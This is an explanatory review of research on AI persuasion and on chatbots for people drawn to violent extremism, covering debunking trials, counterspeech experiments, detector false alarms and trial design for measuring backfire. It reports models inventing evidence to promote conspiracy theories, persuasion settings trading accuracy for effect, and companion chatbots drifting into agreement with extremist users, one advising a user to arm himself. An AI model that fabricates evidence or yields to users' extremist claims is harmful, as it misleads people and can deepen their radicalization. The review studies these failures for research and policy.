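The averages also don't show how many participants failed to move in the intended direction. After the first experiment, researchers analysed 1,058 participants' explanations of why the AI had or hadn't persuaded them. Of these participants, 474 (45 percent) had ratings that were unchanged or higher than before. This is not a backfire rate, because it includes people whose ratings didn't change and the experiment had no control group.

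### Attitudes to refugees

Facts were less effective when the aim was to change an attitude. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of AI dialogue in experiments with 1,358 people in the United Kingdom and Kenya. In one, the AI corrected misconceptions. In another, it interviewed people about their own values, and in a third, it asked them to consider refugees' fears and losses. In the fourth, participants role-played having to leave home or arriving at a border, and described what they thought and felt.

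The table shows how much more each dialogue raised willingness to help refugees than a neutral chat did, in points out of 100.

| Dialogue | United Kingdom | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting misconceptions | 1.1 (not significant) | 6.9 |
| Interview | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Empathy | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Role-play | 9.7 | 12.6 |

The role-play also raised support for policies that help refugees, by about 6 points in each country. None of the dialogues changed how warm or trustworthy people thought refugees were. In a separate British experiment, people who had done the role-play were still more supportive two weeks later, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

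Bashardoust and colleagues argue that facts have a limited effect on attitudes to refugees because those attitudes depend on identity and a sense of threat. That is plausible, but the weak result in Britain has other possible explanations. The British participants leaned to the left and may have had few misconceptions to correct. The role-play also had twelve rounds while the other dialogues had six, although it still outperformed them when the researchers adjusted for how long people spent talking. Participants who had just spent twelve rounds imagining life as a refugee could also easily guess which answers the researchers wanted.

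A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had a different result. In it, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Of the strategies tested, telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked best. Instructions based on deep canvassing, a method of sympathetic doorstep conversation, did worse than just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. So role-play isn't generally the best way to change attitudes, though it may work well for attitudes towards a group of people.

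### AI replies to hateful posts

The best-known failure is an experiment on X, described in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned 2,664 users who had posted hate to receive one of four kinds of public reply, or none. Each reply either appealed to empathy or warned that such posts could damage the user's reputation or career, and was either prewritten or written by the language model Llama 3 for the particular post. The replies came from accounts that looked like ordinary people's.

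| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Prewritten, empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| AI-written, empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Prewritten, warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| AI-written, warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Only two of the twelve comparisons with the group that got no reply showed a statistically significant difference. The prewritten warning reduced hateful posts by about one per user. The AI's appeal to empathy made users 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete the original post, after adjustment for their earlier behaviour. The prewritten appeal had nearly the same effect (2.6 points, p = .055), so the appeal to empathy may be responsible rather than the AI. The result could also be due to chance. If none of the replies had any effect and the twelve comparisons were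 independent, there would still be about a 46 percent chance of at least one significant result.

The paper's other evidence of backfire is that users who received an AI-written warning posted more hate than those who received a prewritten one. But they posted about as much as users who received no warning, so the AI's warning was ineffective rather than harmful. Bär and colleagues suggest that users recognized the AI's writing and felt deceived, or resented artificial empathy, but didn't test either explanation.

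No one seems to have repeated this experiment exactly. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) reports more favourable results for tailored replies, though a persuasive reply doesn't necessarily reduce hateful posting. In *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026) had better results on Reddit. Their software detected insults and posted a calming reply chosen at random from 35 the researchers wrote. The replies reduced the rate of insults, and messages of appreciation worked best, but some strategies didn't work well. The researchers kept the bots out of forums about sports, gaming, mental health and men's rights, where a trial run suggested they would be unwelcome.

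### Private conversations with people who post abuse

A public reply embarrasses its target, so a private conversation might work better. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tried this with the moderators of seven Reddit communities. They invited people whose comments moderators had removed for toxicity, and 893 took part between August 2023 and April 2024. Some talked privately with a chatbot that told stories, appealed to the community's norms or encouraged self-reflection. A control group agreed to take part but had no conversation.

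About 12 percent of the people invited responded. Roughly a fifth of the conversations included some hostility, and in about a fifth the person reflected on their own behaviour. Some expressed remorse, but over the following month none of the chatbots made a statistically significant difference to how toxic people's comments were. The conversations may have gone best with the people who needed them least, because people with a more hostile history were less likely to have a good one.

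The models were older than those in the 2026 conspiracy trials, and better ones might do more.

### AI fact-checks

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an early study of AI fact-checking, tested whether an AI's verdicts helped people tell true headlines from false ones. In one part of the study, participants could choose whether to see the verdict. When the AI wrongly called a true headline false, people who chose to see the verdict were 17 percentage points less likely to believe the headline than people who didn't. When the AI was unsure about a false headline, those who chose to see the verdict were 28 points more likely to believe it.

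The AI's verdicts may not have caused all of this. People who chose to see them were also 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that the AI had correctly called false. The verdicts are unlikely to have caused that, so these people were probably more inclined to believe those headlines anyway. The fall in belief in true headlines is easier to attribute to the verdicts, because people moved in the direction of the AI's mistake.

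Later studies had better results, though none was an exact replication. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports a trial in three countries in which a chatbot improved people's ability to judge accuracy by 0.097 standard deviations, enough to put about 54 percent of its users above the control group's average. Static text and links had no significant effect. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), personalized AI replies also moved people's beliefs towards the truth, including those of people sceptical of the media.

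The quality of AI fact-checks matters more now that so many people ask for them. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of more than 1.5 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. On 188 posts, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3 percent). A user who treats any single verdict as settled will therefore often be relying on a disputed one.

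### More persuasive, less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuaders were more persuasive when they supplied more evidence, but also less accurate. They checked 466,769 claims from the political conversations in their study and rated 81 percent of them accurate. The figure was lower for the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

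The researchers also built a system that generated at least 12 replies at each turn and chose the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The system became less accurate because it selected replies only for persuasiveness, although nobody had told it to mislead anyone.

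The researchers estimated that an AI with the most persuasive settings they tested would shift opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. It would also make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with six, and 30 percent of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent. The number of inaccurate claims per conversation would therefore rise from about one to between six and seven.

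The false claims don't seem to be why the models persuade people. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. A model pushed to make more claims may run out of accurate ones. If so, a designer could require accuracy without making the model much less persuasive, especially since the shorter replies in *Just the Facts* made about a third fewer claims with no detectable loss of effect.

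### Spreading false beliefs

An AI can also use the same kind of conversation to talk people into a conspiracy theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a theory. The researchers told the AI to argue for or against it. An ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against. One participant who was 49 percent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour became 99 percent confident after the AI supplied invented evidence.

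People rated the AI that argued for the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that argued against it. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI persuader is telling the truth, and optimizing for it could make the system worse.

Telling the AI to use only accurate information reduced its effect when promoting conspiracy theories to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking them stayed at about 11 points. The AI could still mislead by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion, and checking each sentence separately would not reveal the problem. For example, an AI could list real secret experiments that governments have carried out on their citizens and leave the user to infer that aircraft trails are another such experiment.

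The last experiment gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can therefore build models that resist such instructions, but they don't always do so.

Immediate corrections worked well. After the researchers revealed the deception and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. The experiments don't show whether a correction would work as well weeks later, or on someone who had since joined a group of fellow believers.

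### Why dialogues succeed where public replies fail

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the gap between the conspiracy dialogues and the replies on social media, but have tested only some of them.

| Possible explanation | Has a trial varied it separately? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and reasoning | Yes, as a bundle | Removing them cut the fall in conspiracy belief from 10.9 to 3.8 points. |
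| Back-and-forth | Yes | A single tailored message kept about 79% of the effect on conspiracy beliefs. |
| Personal fit | Partly | Giving the AI information about the user added 0.4 points on political issues. |
| Consent | No | Voluntary chats with abusive Reddit users didn't change their behaviour. |
| Privacy | No | The same Reddit chats were private. |

The evidence on tailoring messages to individuals seems contradictory. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no benefit from giving the AI a user's opinions or background in advance. Yet a message that answered people's own reasons kept most of the dialogue's effect, while the general list of facts about the Trump and Kirk shootings did little. One possible explanation is that it helps to answer someone's actual argument but not to know their age and party. In a conversation, users soon state that argument, even to an AI that had no information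 about them in advance. No trial has compared a message that answers the person's reasons with an equally long and well-argued one that doesn't.

Consent affects who takes part as well as how they react. The conspiracy trials measured effects on people who had agreed to join a study, whereas Bär and colleagues replied to people without asking them first. If 12 percent of people accept an invitation to talk, as on Reddit, and the conversation lowers their belief by 7 points, the average fall among everyone invited is 0.84 points. Some of the gap between dialogues and public replies may therefore come from measuring effects on different groups of people.

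The Reddit chats suggest that consent and privacy aren't enough on their own. But those chatbots used stories, norms and self-reflection, and the replies on X used empathy and warnings, so neither trial tested the kind of evidence that worked against conspiracy theories. Such evidence might not have helped much, because an insult often contains no claim to refute.

The trials also measured different outcomes. The conspiracy trials measured people's beliefs a few minutes after the conversation, while the social media trials tracked people's behavior for weeks. To separate these explanations, a trial could start with people who had posted the same false claim, randomly give them a factual or an emotional answer, in public or in private, and follow both their beliefs and their posts.

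## Whether those results carry over to people drawn to violence

The trials so far recruited people who believed conspiracy theories, held political opinions or posted abuse, not people considering violence. Several organizations are nonetheless building chatbots for people drawn to extremism, and at least one has tried its chatbot on former militants.

### What exists now

ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup, is working on the tool that could reach the most people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired it to help users in crisis. When an AI detects signs that someone may harm themselves, for example, it sends them to ThroughLine, which looks for a suitable service nearby among 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. According to the Reuters report *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (Kaye, 2026), ThroughLine hopes to do something similar for people who show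 violent extremist tendencies on ChatGPT and other AI platforms. Its tool would probably combine a specialized chatbot with referrals to human services. The company was discussing the project with the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism that began after a terrorist murdered 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019.

In April 2026 the tool was in testing and had no release date, and ThroughLine doesn't seem to have launched it since. ThroughLine's *For Trust & Safety Teams* advertises an AI guide called FirstStep and helplines for 24 kinds of crisis. Its examples include suicide, eating disorders, sexual assault and scams, but not extremism, and in August ThroughLine's home page still listed no extremism service. For now, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, ChatGPT guides people at risk of self-harm to support, but the company may cut off users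 who seem to be planning violence.

Champion (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Disengagement, and Terrorism Prevention*, describes two smaller projects, using figures from the organizations that run them. In 2025 the company Mythos Labs offered its chatbot Aldous to 52 former members of Islamic State and of two Southeast Asian militant groups. All of them were in rehabilitation programmes in Indonesia or the Philippines and could talk to Aldous on WhatsApp or Facebook Messenger. After three months, 61 percent had lower risk levels and none had higher ones.

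These figures don't show that Aldous helped. Champion mentions no control group, and the rehabilitation programmes may have lowered the risk on their own. Aldous also produces risk assessments for staff, and if the 61 percent comes from those, it relies on the chatbot's assessment of its own results. None of the 52 people showed an increase in risk, but that is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6 percent.

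In France, the prevention centre CAPRI has built a chatbot that draws on its experience advising families who fear that a relative is radicalizing. The chatbot gives information and refers serious cases to professionals, so it sorts enquiries more than it persuades. About 50 people use it each month, and CAPRI thinks that about ten of them really need help.

### The case in six premises

An AI persuader can prevent violence by changing minds only if all of the following are true:

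1. AI dialogue weakens the beliefs it addresses.
2. Commitment to violence rests on such beliefs, and not mainly on belonging, grievance or status.
3. The people at risk will start the conversation and stay in it.
4. They won't feel watched or coerced.
5. The AI will hold its position.
6. A change of belief lowers the risk of violence.

The argument needs all six premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all six were true would be 26 percent. Research has concentrated on premise 1, but even certainty about it would raise that chance only to 33 percent. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why better debunking results alone can't settle the matter.

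### Beliefs, belonging and grievance

Premise 1 has the best evidence, since AI dialogues have repeatedly weakened belief in conspiracy theories. Such theories matter for extremism because they often connect a vague grievance to a definite ideology, as Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) note in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*. For example, a man who has lost his job may come to believe that a secret elite is replacing people like him with migrants. An AI can dispute that claim with evidence, but it can't disprove "violence is justified" in the same way, because that is a moral judgement. The dialogues about Charlie Kirk's murder made no detectable difference to people's answers about political violence.

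Premise 2 is much weaker. Champion, who has worked as a mediator with people convicted of terrorism in France, writes that people who join violent extremism have often broken with their family, friends or institutions. Rehabilitation programmes try to rebuild such ties, which he thinks software can't do. Suppose the man who lost his job has found his only friends in a far-right gaming group. An AI might convince him that the replacement theory is false, but he would still want to go back to the group to see his friends.

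Beliefs and relationships can also be hard to separate. In *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot*, Varga (2026) describes the man who went to Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged about 5,000 messages with a chatbot girlfriend on the companion service Replika. According to Dukić and colleagues, he thought she was an angelic being guiding his destiny. An AI trying to debunk that false belief would have had to compete with what felt to him like a romance.

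Varga adds that someone who develops extremist views in conversation with an AI may experience them as his own reasoning, because the AI has been repeating his words back to him. Programmes that work by discrediting a recruiter or a propaganda channel would then have no target. This is a good objection to messages such as "don't let them manipulate you", but a weaker one to evidence-based dialogue, which addresses a person's reasons wherever they came from.

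If a chatbot's main job is to refer people to human help, premise 2 matters less, because the human helpers can deal with loneliness or a grievance. Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told Kaye that ThroughLine's idea was good because "relationship dynamics" matter as well as content. But he added that its success may depend on how good the follow-up and the services are. A chatbot that refers a man to a helpline with no experience of extremism may achieve little.

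### Volunteers and people who never asked for help

Participants in the conspiracy trials had signed up for paid research, whereas someone whom a detector flags on ChatGPT has not asked for an intervention and may have been enjoying the conversation it interrupts.

The evidence on premise 3 is thin and mixed. Eighty percent of the former militants chose to talk to Aldous, and one former Islamic State fighter said he chatted with it "as if he were my friend". But these former militants were already in rehabilitation programmes and may have wanted to look cooperative. When researchers invited strangers on Reddit to talk about their abusive comments, only about 12 percent responded.

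Blasiak writes that the effect of a first contact usually fades, because people in the early stages of radicalization may be ambivalent, defensive or afraid of stigma. Elliot Taylor, a former youth worker who founded ThroughLine, is more optimistic because people in distress tell chatbots things they are too embarrassed to tell a person. This suggests that people at risk will start a conversation. They may still leave when ChatGPT tries to hand them over to a different chatbot, since they chose to confide in ChatGPT and not in a counter-extremism service.

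### One real case in 110

Suppose a platform has 10 million users, and 1 in 100,000 is at risk of violence. Its detector flags 90 percent of the people at risk and 0.1 percent of everyone else.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 10,000 | 10,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,090 flagged users are at risk, or about 1 in 110. The detector misclassifies few users, but so few are at risk that false alarms far outnumber real cases. For half of the flagged users to be at risk, the detector could wrongly flag only about 9 people in every million.

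A second check by human reviewers would help. If they cleared 99 percent of the false alarms and kept 90 percent of the real cases, 81 people at risk and 100 false alarms would remain. That assumes the reviewers don't repeat the detector's mistakes, which is optimistic if they read the same messages and have no other information about the user.

The result also depends on what the detector is designed to detect. If it were designed to detect extremist opinions, and 1 user in 100 held them, about nine in ten flagged users would actually hold them. A company could truthfully advertise that figure, but hardly any of the flagged users would ever be violent.

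Real detectors may do worse than the one in this example. Blasiak reports that false positives are common, that detectors have few behavioural signals to use, and that most models classify posts rather than people. It is hard to tell from a single angry post whether its writer is dangerous. Even experts disagree about what counts as dangerous. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Mackenzie Rice of the Christchurch Call Foundation, whose team tested 11 chatbots for radicalization risk. The team's human judges often disagreed about the risk, so it counted a conversation as a failure if most of them considered it one.

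### What happens to the other 10,000

The detector might mistakenly flag a student writing an essay on jihadism, a novelist, or someone venting after an argument. Nobody seems to have tested how such people react when an AI treats them as possible extremists. Reactance theory suggests that some would resent it because it threatens their freedom to ask questions. Many would probably not care, but others might stop using the chatbot for things they need, such as medical information. If the detector responded to words common in discussions of Islam, the chatbot would mostly be harassing innocent Muslims.

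Let b be the average benefit to the people at risk whom the detector flags, and h the average harm to the people it flags by mistake. The system does more good than harm only if

90b > 10,000h

so b must be more than 111 times h. That is possible, because preventing one murder would justify a great deal of annoyance. But suppose the chatbot helped one in ten of the people at risk and hardened the views of one in a thousand of the others. It would then help nine people and harden ten. Those ten would start out much less dangerous than the nine, so the system might still be worthwhile, but the case for it would no longer be obvious.

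The harm depends on the kind of intervention. A message reading "we have detected signs of extremism" wrongly accuses 10,000 people. An offer to talk about stress or loneliness makes no such accusation, and anyone can ignore it. But it may be less effective, since a committed extremist might not think he has that kind of problem.

### Being watched

Even a gentle offer of help could feel like surveillance. In Blasiak's workshops, people who work in violence prevention worried that users would see a covert or overly assertive chatbot as manipulative. They thought that one misunderstanding, or an unclear disclosure that the "person" a user had been talking to was an AI, could permanently put someone off seeking help.

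Premise 4 is especially hard to satisfy if a tool might report its users to the police. ThroughLine hasn't decided whether its tool would alert the authorities about dangerous users, and Taylor says any decision would consider whether an alert might provoke the user. A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, shows what can happen when the police aren't alerted. According to reports and lawsuits that Varga recounts, OpenAI's systems flagged a user in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". The lawsuits allege that several employees recommended contacting the police, but the company closed the account instead. The user opened a second account and killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI has since said it would now refer such an account to law enforcement.

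Varga wants companies to monitor conversations for patterns that develop over weeks, and to create formal routes for reporting people to the police and intelligence agencies. He has a professional interest in this because he developed a system that monitors conversations with AI. Dukić and colleagues want the law to define narrow thresholds for reporting credible and imminent threats, drawing on the rules that let clinicians break confidentiality. A narrow threshold fits an AI persuader better. If users thought that voicing an extremist opinion could get them reported to the police, the people who hold such opinions would have the strongest reason not to discuss them.

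Most of the former militants in the Aldous project talked even though they knew staff would see everything they wrote. Monitoring may still stop people from being honest. Champion warns that some people hide their beliefs and tell institutions what they want to hear, and a chatbot that reports to the people running someone's rehabilitation gives him a reason to hide his.

### Chatbots that give ground

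Dukić and colleagues tested premise 5 for the London organization ISD and published the results in July 2026. Two analysts posed as users who expressed antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants. Some of these users were curious or aggrieved, and others were already convinced or wanted to act. The analysts had 18 conversations, usually of ten exchanges, with each of ten chatbots and scored every reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk). The table shows six of the chatbots.

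| Chatbot | Type | Average risk | Change from first to tenth reply | Replies scoring 4 or 5, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | General-purpose | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | General-purpose | 1.4 | +0.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | General-purpose | 1.4 | +0.5 | 2 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | +0.8 | 6 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | +1.5 | 22 |
| Arya | From the fringe network Gab | 4.2 | 0.0 | 162 |

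Nomi, a companion chatbot that people use for friendship or romance, yielded the most. Its average score rose from 1.4 in the first reply to 2.9 in the tenth, and in some conversations it rejected an extremist claim at first but adopted it by the end. At the end of one such conversation, quoted in Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, Nomi wrote, "I will no longer defend feminism."

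Dukić and colleagues write that even Arya argued strongly against violence. But in one conversation about migrants, it told the user to "arm your household now" and suggested forming a patrol of "trusted White men", which is hard to reconcile with that description.

Part of the drift may come from how ISD ran the tests. Only the first two prompts in each conversation were fixed. After that, the analysts could improvise, and they pressed harder when they noticed a chatbot validating harmful claims or contradicting itself, so later prompts may have been more difficult. ISD also gave the companion characters traits including "judgement-free", "edgy" and "loyal", which may have encouraged them to agree. Still, Claude did not drift under similar pressure, so drift is not inevitable.

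*Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* reports worse results from the companion platform Ourdream AI, where simulated users representing seven ideologies talked to three kinds of companion. In 28 percent of the interactions, the conversation reached explicit violence without active discouragement. Companions with dominant personalities reinforced extremism most.

Nobody had instructed these chatbots to talk users out of extremism, and one with such instructions might be firmer. Developers are also working on gradual drift, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges over time. But an AI persuader built on a model that yields to pressure would be talking with people who are unusually likely to apply it.

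### Yielding and reactance

An AI can make a user more extreme by agreeing with him or by annoying him. Suppose he says that migrants are destroying his country. If the AI gradually starts to agree, he may leave more certain of his view and pleased with the chat. Reactance is a risk only if the AI lectures him, in which case he may leave angry and think up new arguments for what he already believed.

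An evaluator can detect yielding by reading what the AI wrote. Reactance is harder to detect, because replies that are all polite and accurate might still anger the user. ISD's analysts were role-playing, so their tests can show whether a chatbot yields but not whether it provokes real users.

Making an AI gentler may reduce reactance but encourage it to yield to the user, while making it firmer may do the opposite. ISD's results suggest that designers don't have to choose, because an AI can apparently sympathize with a man's anger about losing his job without accepting his explanation of who is to blame. ChatGPT acknowledged users' feelings in 43 percent of its replies, and none of its replies scored as high risk. Nomi acknowledged them in 16 percent, and 22 of its replies were high risk.

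### From changed beliefs to less violence

Nobody has tested premise 6 for an AI persuader, and testing it would be difficult because reoffending is rare even among people convicted of terrorism. Champion cites a study of 629 people convicted of terrorism in the United States between 2001 and 2020. About 3 percent committed another offence, and none of those offences was terrorism. At that rate, one or two of the 52 people in the Aldous project would reoffend without any chatbot, and probably none would commit another terrorist act. Mythos Labs could therefore report no further terrorism among them even if Aldous had no effect.

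Some people do return to terrorism. Among 133 people who carried out jihadist attacks in Europe between 2014 and 2022, about 9 percent had an earlier terrorism conviction. That figure leaves out everyone who was convicted and didn't later carry out an attack, so it isn't a reoffending rate. But even a low rate can matter, because a dozen attackers can kill many people.

Most later convictions of people with a terrorism record are for ordinary crimes with no ideological motive, so a job or a stable home might prevent more of them than a change of belief would. In the Somali trial, former militants became less willing to rejoin their group but more accepting of coercion, so one improved attitude should not be treated as proof of lower risk either. A man who stops believing that his enemies are plotting against him has one less reason to attack them, but how much that lowers the risk is unknown.

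### The cost of offering nothing

Doubts about these premises don't settle the matter, because most people at risk never meet a good mentor who could help them instead. In GZERO Media's *How AI is changing violent extremism and radicalization* (2026), Paul Ash of the Christchurch Call Foundation says that private conversations with AI have fewer checks and balances than other platforms. On a forum, another user may notice that someone is drifting towards violence and argue with him or report him, but in a private chat only the AI can respond.

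Supporters of chatbots also point out that refusing to talk can be dangerous too. Taylor told Kaye that if an AI shuts down a conversation about a crisis, "no one knows that happened, and that person might still be without support". Kaye cites a 2025 study from New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which found that stricter moderation had driven militant sympathizers to less regulated platforms such as Telegram. Someone banned from ChatGPT could likewise move to Arya, which gave high-risk replies 90 percent of the time in ISD's tests.

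Blasiak adds that most online interventions can't build trust because they consist of a single contact, such as a click on an advertisement. A chatbot could continue the conversation over several days and help someone work up to meeting a youth worker. Galen Lamphere-Englund, a counterterrorism adviser who represents the Christchurch Call, hopes to offer ThroughLine's product to parents and gaming forum moderators as well. Parents and moderators would be asking for help, so this use would avoid much of the trouble with premises 3 and 4.

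The practitioners in Blasiak's workshops all agreed that chatbots should support human relationships, not replace them. Some also feared that a chatbot with values and data from rich Western countries would impose those values elsewhere. In practice, the field also has no common approach for a chatbot to follow. Organizations differ on how to assess people and when to involve someone more senior, and German practitioners described very different far-right scenes in the east and west of the country. Researchers also know little about whether long conversations with an AI make people dependent on it or less trusting of human help.

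Blasiak would restrict chatbots to low-risk, early-stage cases. Dukić and colleagues are more open to using them, alongside professionals, with people who already hold firm extremist beliefs, and want the UK government to fund independently evaluated pilots. Blasiak's limit is safer, but it excludes many of the people for whom having no alternative is most dangerous. Pilots under close human supervision could test whether the limit is necessary.

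Comparing a chatbot with no intervention is fair only for people whom no programme would otherwise reach. If an overstretched service gave a chatbot to people who would otherwise have had a mentor, the fair comparison would be with the mentor.

A general-purpose chatbot can also do some of this work without a detector. It can answer an extremist claim when it comes up, as Claude mostly did in ISD's tests, and suggest that the user talk to someone they trust. Correcting a false statement about migrants doesn't require deciding that the user is dangerous, so there are no false alarms and no handover during which the user might leave. This approach can't reach people who have chosen Arya because it agrees with them.

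## How to measure backfire: comparisons, outcomes and sample sizes

Anyone who releases an AI persuader needs evidence that it doesn't make people more extreme, but ordinary trials seldom provide that evidence. Most trials test whether a message helps. If one finds no significant harm, the message may be harmless, or the trial may have been too small to detect harm.

Suppose researchers give a chatbot to 50 people who sympathize with an armed group and nothing to 50 similar people. Afterwards, support for violence is 0.2 standard deviations higher in the chatbot group, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.59. This result is compatible with a rise of more than half a standard deviation, but because the interval also includes zero, the company that made the chatbot could truthfully announce that the trial found no significant harm.

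Evaluators often fail to distinguish programmes that have no effect from programmes that backfire. Braddock (2020), in *Experimentation & Quasi-Experimentation in Countering Violent Extremism*, describes a 2018 evaluation of 33 British deradicalization programmes that had claimed success rates of 90 percent or more. The evaluators concluded that 31 of them either had no effect or were counterproductive. Wolfowicz, Weisburd and Hasisi (2022), in *Counter-Radicalization Interventions*, say that too few evaluations exist to confirm or refute claims of harm.

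### Ruling out harm beyond a margin

A trial can show that any harm from a message is smaller than a chosen amount, but it can't prove that the harm is exactly zero, because every estimate has some uncertainty. The trial's designers set a harm margin in advance, the largest worsening they will tolerate, and then check that the whole confidence interval lies on the safe side of it.

Drug researchers call this a non-inferiority test. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) covers its use for safety. A company has to show that its treatment doesn't cause an unacceptably large increase in side effects compared with another treatment, a placebo or no treatment.

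The table gives invented results for five trials with a margin of 0.1 standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more support for violence than in the control group.

| Trial | Estimate | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | −0.07 to 0.07 | Any harm is below the margin. |
| B | 0.00 | −0.23 to 0.23 | The trial is inconclusive. |
| C | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.09 | The message does harm, but less than the margin. |
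| D | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.15 | The message does harm, perhaps more than the margin. |
| E | 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.27 | The message does more harm than the margin. |

Trials A and B have the same estimate, but only A is evidence of safety. A would have had about 1,100 people in each group, and B about 100. Trial C passes even though the message does some harm, so passing can't be the only condition for release. The European Medicines Agency likewise says that meeting a margin doesn't settle whether a treatment's benefits outweigh its risks.

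With a 90 percent interval, a message whose true harm equals the margin has a 5 percent chance of passing. The agency prefers 95 percent intervals, which reduce that chance to 2.5 percent.

### Choosing the margin

The margin should depend on how much harm is tolerable, not on how many people the researchers can recruit. If no trial of a feasible size could rule out an important difference, the European Medicines Agency wants researchers to admit this instead of picking a margin they can meet. It also rejects wider margins based on a treatment's hoped-for advantages. By that rule, a company couldn't justify a wider margin for hardening by saying it expects its chatbot to reach more people.

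Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, suggests that if researchers in a field consider a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations noteworthy, they can't dismiss an equal difference in the other direction as trivial. Studies of counter-messaging therefore need a narrow margin, because its benefits are often small. For example, the climate messages that Rode and colleagues pooled improved attitudes by only 0.09 standard deviations.

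Even 0.1 standard deviations may be too much to allow for a system with millions of users. Suppose support for violence follows a bell curve, and the top 1 percent of people would help an armed group. If a message raised everyone's support by 0.1 standard deviations, 1.3 percent would be above the same threshold, which is about 3,000 more people in an audience of a million.

Riesthuis reviewed psychology studies that tested results against the smallest effect worth caring about. Many researchers didn't properly justify the figure they chose, and some set it after collecting their data.

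### How many people a trial needs

For a message with no true effect, each of two equal groups needs

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / m²

Here m is the margin in standard deviations. Setting z₁ at 1.645 limits the chance of passing a message whose harm equals the margin to 5 percent. Setting z₂ at 0.842 gives a harmless message an 80 percent chance of passing (80 percent power). For a margin of 0.1, the formula gives 2(1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.1², or about 1,240 people per group. *A broad v. focused digital intervention for recurrent binge eating*, a trial of online treatments, used the same standards with a margin of 0.25 and needed 198 people per group, which matches the formula.

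To rule out harm to people at risk, all 1,240 people in each group must be at risk. If only 5 percent of recruits are at risk and nobody screens them first, the trial has to recruit about 49,500 people. The table also shows a stricter standard, which requires 90 percent power and allows a 2.5 percent chance of passing a message whose harm equals the margin. Axelsson describes this standard as a common recommendation for such trials.

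| Margin | At-risk people per group | Total recruits if 5% are at risk | Per group, stricter standard | Total recruits, stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4,950 | 197,800 | 8,410 | 336,200 |
| 0.1 | 1,240 | 49,500 | 2,100 | 84,100 |
| 0.2 | 310 | 12,400 | 530 | 21,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of people needed. The number also depends on the message's true effect. If the message lowers support by 0.1, a study with a margin of 0.1 needs only 310 people per group, because the effect is twice as far from the margin as no effect would be. If the message raises support by 0.05, the study needs 4,950 people per group to show that the harm is below 0.1.

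Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by also measuring support before the message. If earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the required number from 1,240 people per group to about 630. Trials need to start with more people if some will drop out before a follow-up survey. Two months after their study of the first Trump shooting, Costello and colleagues got answers from 58 percent of the participants with conspiratorial views. At that rate, a trial would have to start with about 2,120 people per group to have 1,240 at the end.

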